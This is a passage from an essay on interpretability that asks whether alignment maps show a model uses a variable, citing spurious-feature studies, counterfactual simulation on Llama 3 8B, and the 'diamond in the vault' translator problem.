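Exploitation seems to exclude gerrymandered matches, since a system is unlikely to succeed because of a relation we made up by listing cases. But exploitation is hard to test. Researchers usually change a variable and see whether the output changes as they predicted, and a variable can pass this test even if the system does not use it.

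In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for a way to detect such variables. They moved activations to many points in the plane of the two directions that their map had combined, and recorded how the model's output changed. For comparison, they did the same for a genuine variable, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model prefers singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region where it prefers plural verbs.

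For the spurious variable linking gender to the verb, the activations for sentences about men and women were separate, but the output was constant across the region containing both groups. The model switched verbs only when the researchers moved the activations perpendicular to the direction that separated the groups.

Finding a unique match does not show that the model uses the matched feature either. Sutter and colleagues note that an alignment could be the only possible one and still rely on a spurious connection. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about methods guaranteed to recover a feature uniquely, since a model need not compute with that feature.

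### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' result without much concern. If some alignment map makes an algorithm fit a network, we can control the network by changing the algorithm's variables, and they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. They say such a claim would be about all we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs to one network at one time. In practice, we see a small sample of what a system does and want to predict what it will do with other inputs or after further training.

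One example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces, and then comparing the two results, we should expect the child to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, because the child only has to recognise whether the arrows match and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. If the child fails, we conclude that the original procedure covered only faces.

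Testing a translator on new cases is useful only if we fix the translator before we look at them. An alignment map that is just a list has no entry for a new arrow until somebody works out the right answer and adds it. If we can add entries afterwards, any translator can pass. Newman's objection depends on the same difference, between choosing a relation to fit a structure and finding that a relation we had already chosen has that structure.

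As evidence, Geiger and colleagues cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether knowing a model's algorithm helps us predict when its answers will be correct. The experiments mainly used the language model Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lies between two others. The proposed algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers "yes" if it is within both.

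Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the activations that encode one of the algorithm's variables in a new question. It puts them into several older questions that the model answered correctly, and checks whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model has probably computed the variable in its usual way, so its answer to the new question is probably right. Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer, and with a probe that they trained on right and wrong answers, which reads the activations at the end of the question. They then changed something irrelevant, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

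| Method | Original prices | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe on the end of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar questions and the worst on new ones. A probe that read the algorithm's own variables also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so reading the right variables was not enough to preserve performance on new questions. Across ten such shifts from familiar to new questions in five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best in eight. It did not beat the model's confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, probably because these questions have little in common except their format and so share no algorithm for it to find.

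These results support Geiger and colleagues' claim that finding the right variables helps with new cases, but they don't show that gerrymandered maps would fail, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and took their algorithms from earlier research. In Sutter and colleagues' tests on a trained language model, a flexible non-linear map also worked perfectly on names it had not been trained on. The maps in *Parasite Features* passed tests on new sentences of the same kind, although the variable they found was spurious.

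Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers that controlled the output well but predicted poorly whether it would be correct. They think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right. They suggest that if two candidates control the output equally well, we should prefer the one that predicts better. This would help us choose between algorithms that fit a network equally well, like those Méloux and colleagues found for "exclusive or".

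*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the same approach to a model that judges whether computer programs are correct. It looks for the variable that determines the model's verdict, then separately for signs of whether the program is correct and whether the verdict is correct. The paper distinguishes these because a variable can completely determine the verdict even when the verdict is wrong.

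### The diamond in the vault

Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 ordinary situations in which the camera shows what is in the vault, and that three candidate translators for "the diamond is in the vault" match every label. One is a list of the 1,000 answers, with a coin flip for anything else. Another is the human simulator, which answers as someone watching the video would. The last is the direct translator, which reads the diamond's position from the system's own variables. The table shows how each candidate fares if we add further requirements:

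| Requirement | List | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match labels on thefts that we stage ourselves | passes if we extend the list | fails | passes |
| Have a short description | fails | passes if a short rule can read what a viewer would believe | passes if a short rule can read the diamond's position |
| Correspond to something the system uses | fails | passes if the system gains by tracking what people believe | passes if the system gains by tracking the diamond |
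| Predict new ordinary situations | about half right | passes | passes |
| Predict new thefts with a doctored camera | about half right | fails | passes |

The list is easy to exclude. The human simulator is harder to exclude, because the tests that clearly do so use thefts with a doctored camera, and we need to know what really happened in those thefts. We can stage some of them by taking the diamond and altering the picture ourselves. But a translator that gives the answers the people who staged the theft would give also passes these tests, and it is wrong only about thefts that would fool those people too.

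A preference for short descriptions might favour the direct translator, since the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from a picture. But a system that has learned from human writing may already have variables for what people would believe, and a rule that reads them could be short. If the system's ontology is very different from ours, a short rule for "diamond" may not exist.

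Using the labels also assumes that the system is right. Geiger and colleagues accept that a variable represents something only if it can misrepresent it. If a thief has deceived the system as well as the people, the system's variables represent the diamond as being in the vault, and a correct translator should answer "yes". That answer looks like the translator's mistake when it is scored against the truth.

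Use is hardest to test in the situations that matter most. If we trained the system to predict the camera's picture, the diamond's position normally affects its predictions, so we can change the variable for that position and see whether the predicted picture changes. Once a thief has doctored the camera, the picture should be the same wherever the diamond is, so changing the variable should have no effect even if it is the right one. We would have to test use on another prediction that still depends on the diamond, such as the reading of a scale underneath it. But if we can read the scale ourselves, we can use it to label the theft. If the thief has falsified the readings of the scale and every other instrument we have, we can neither label the theft nor test use through a prediction we can check.
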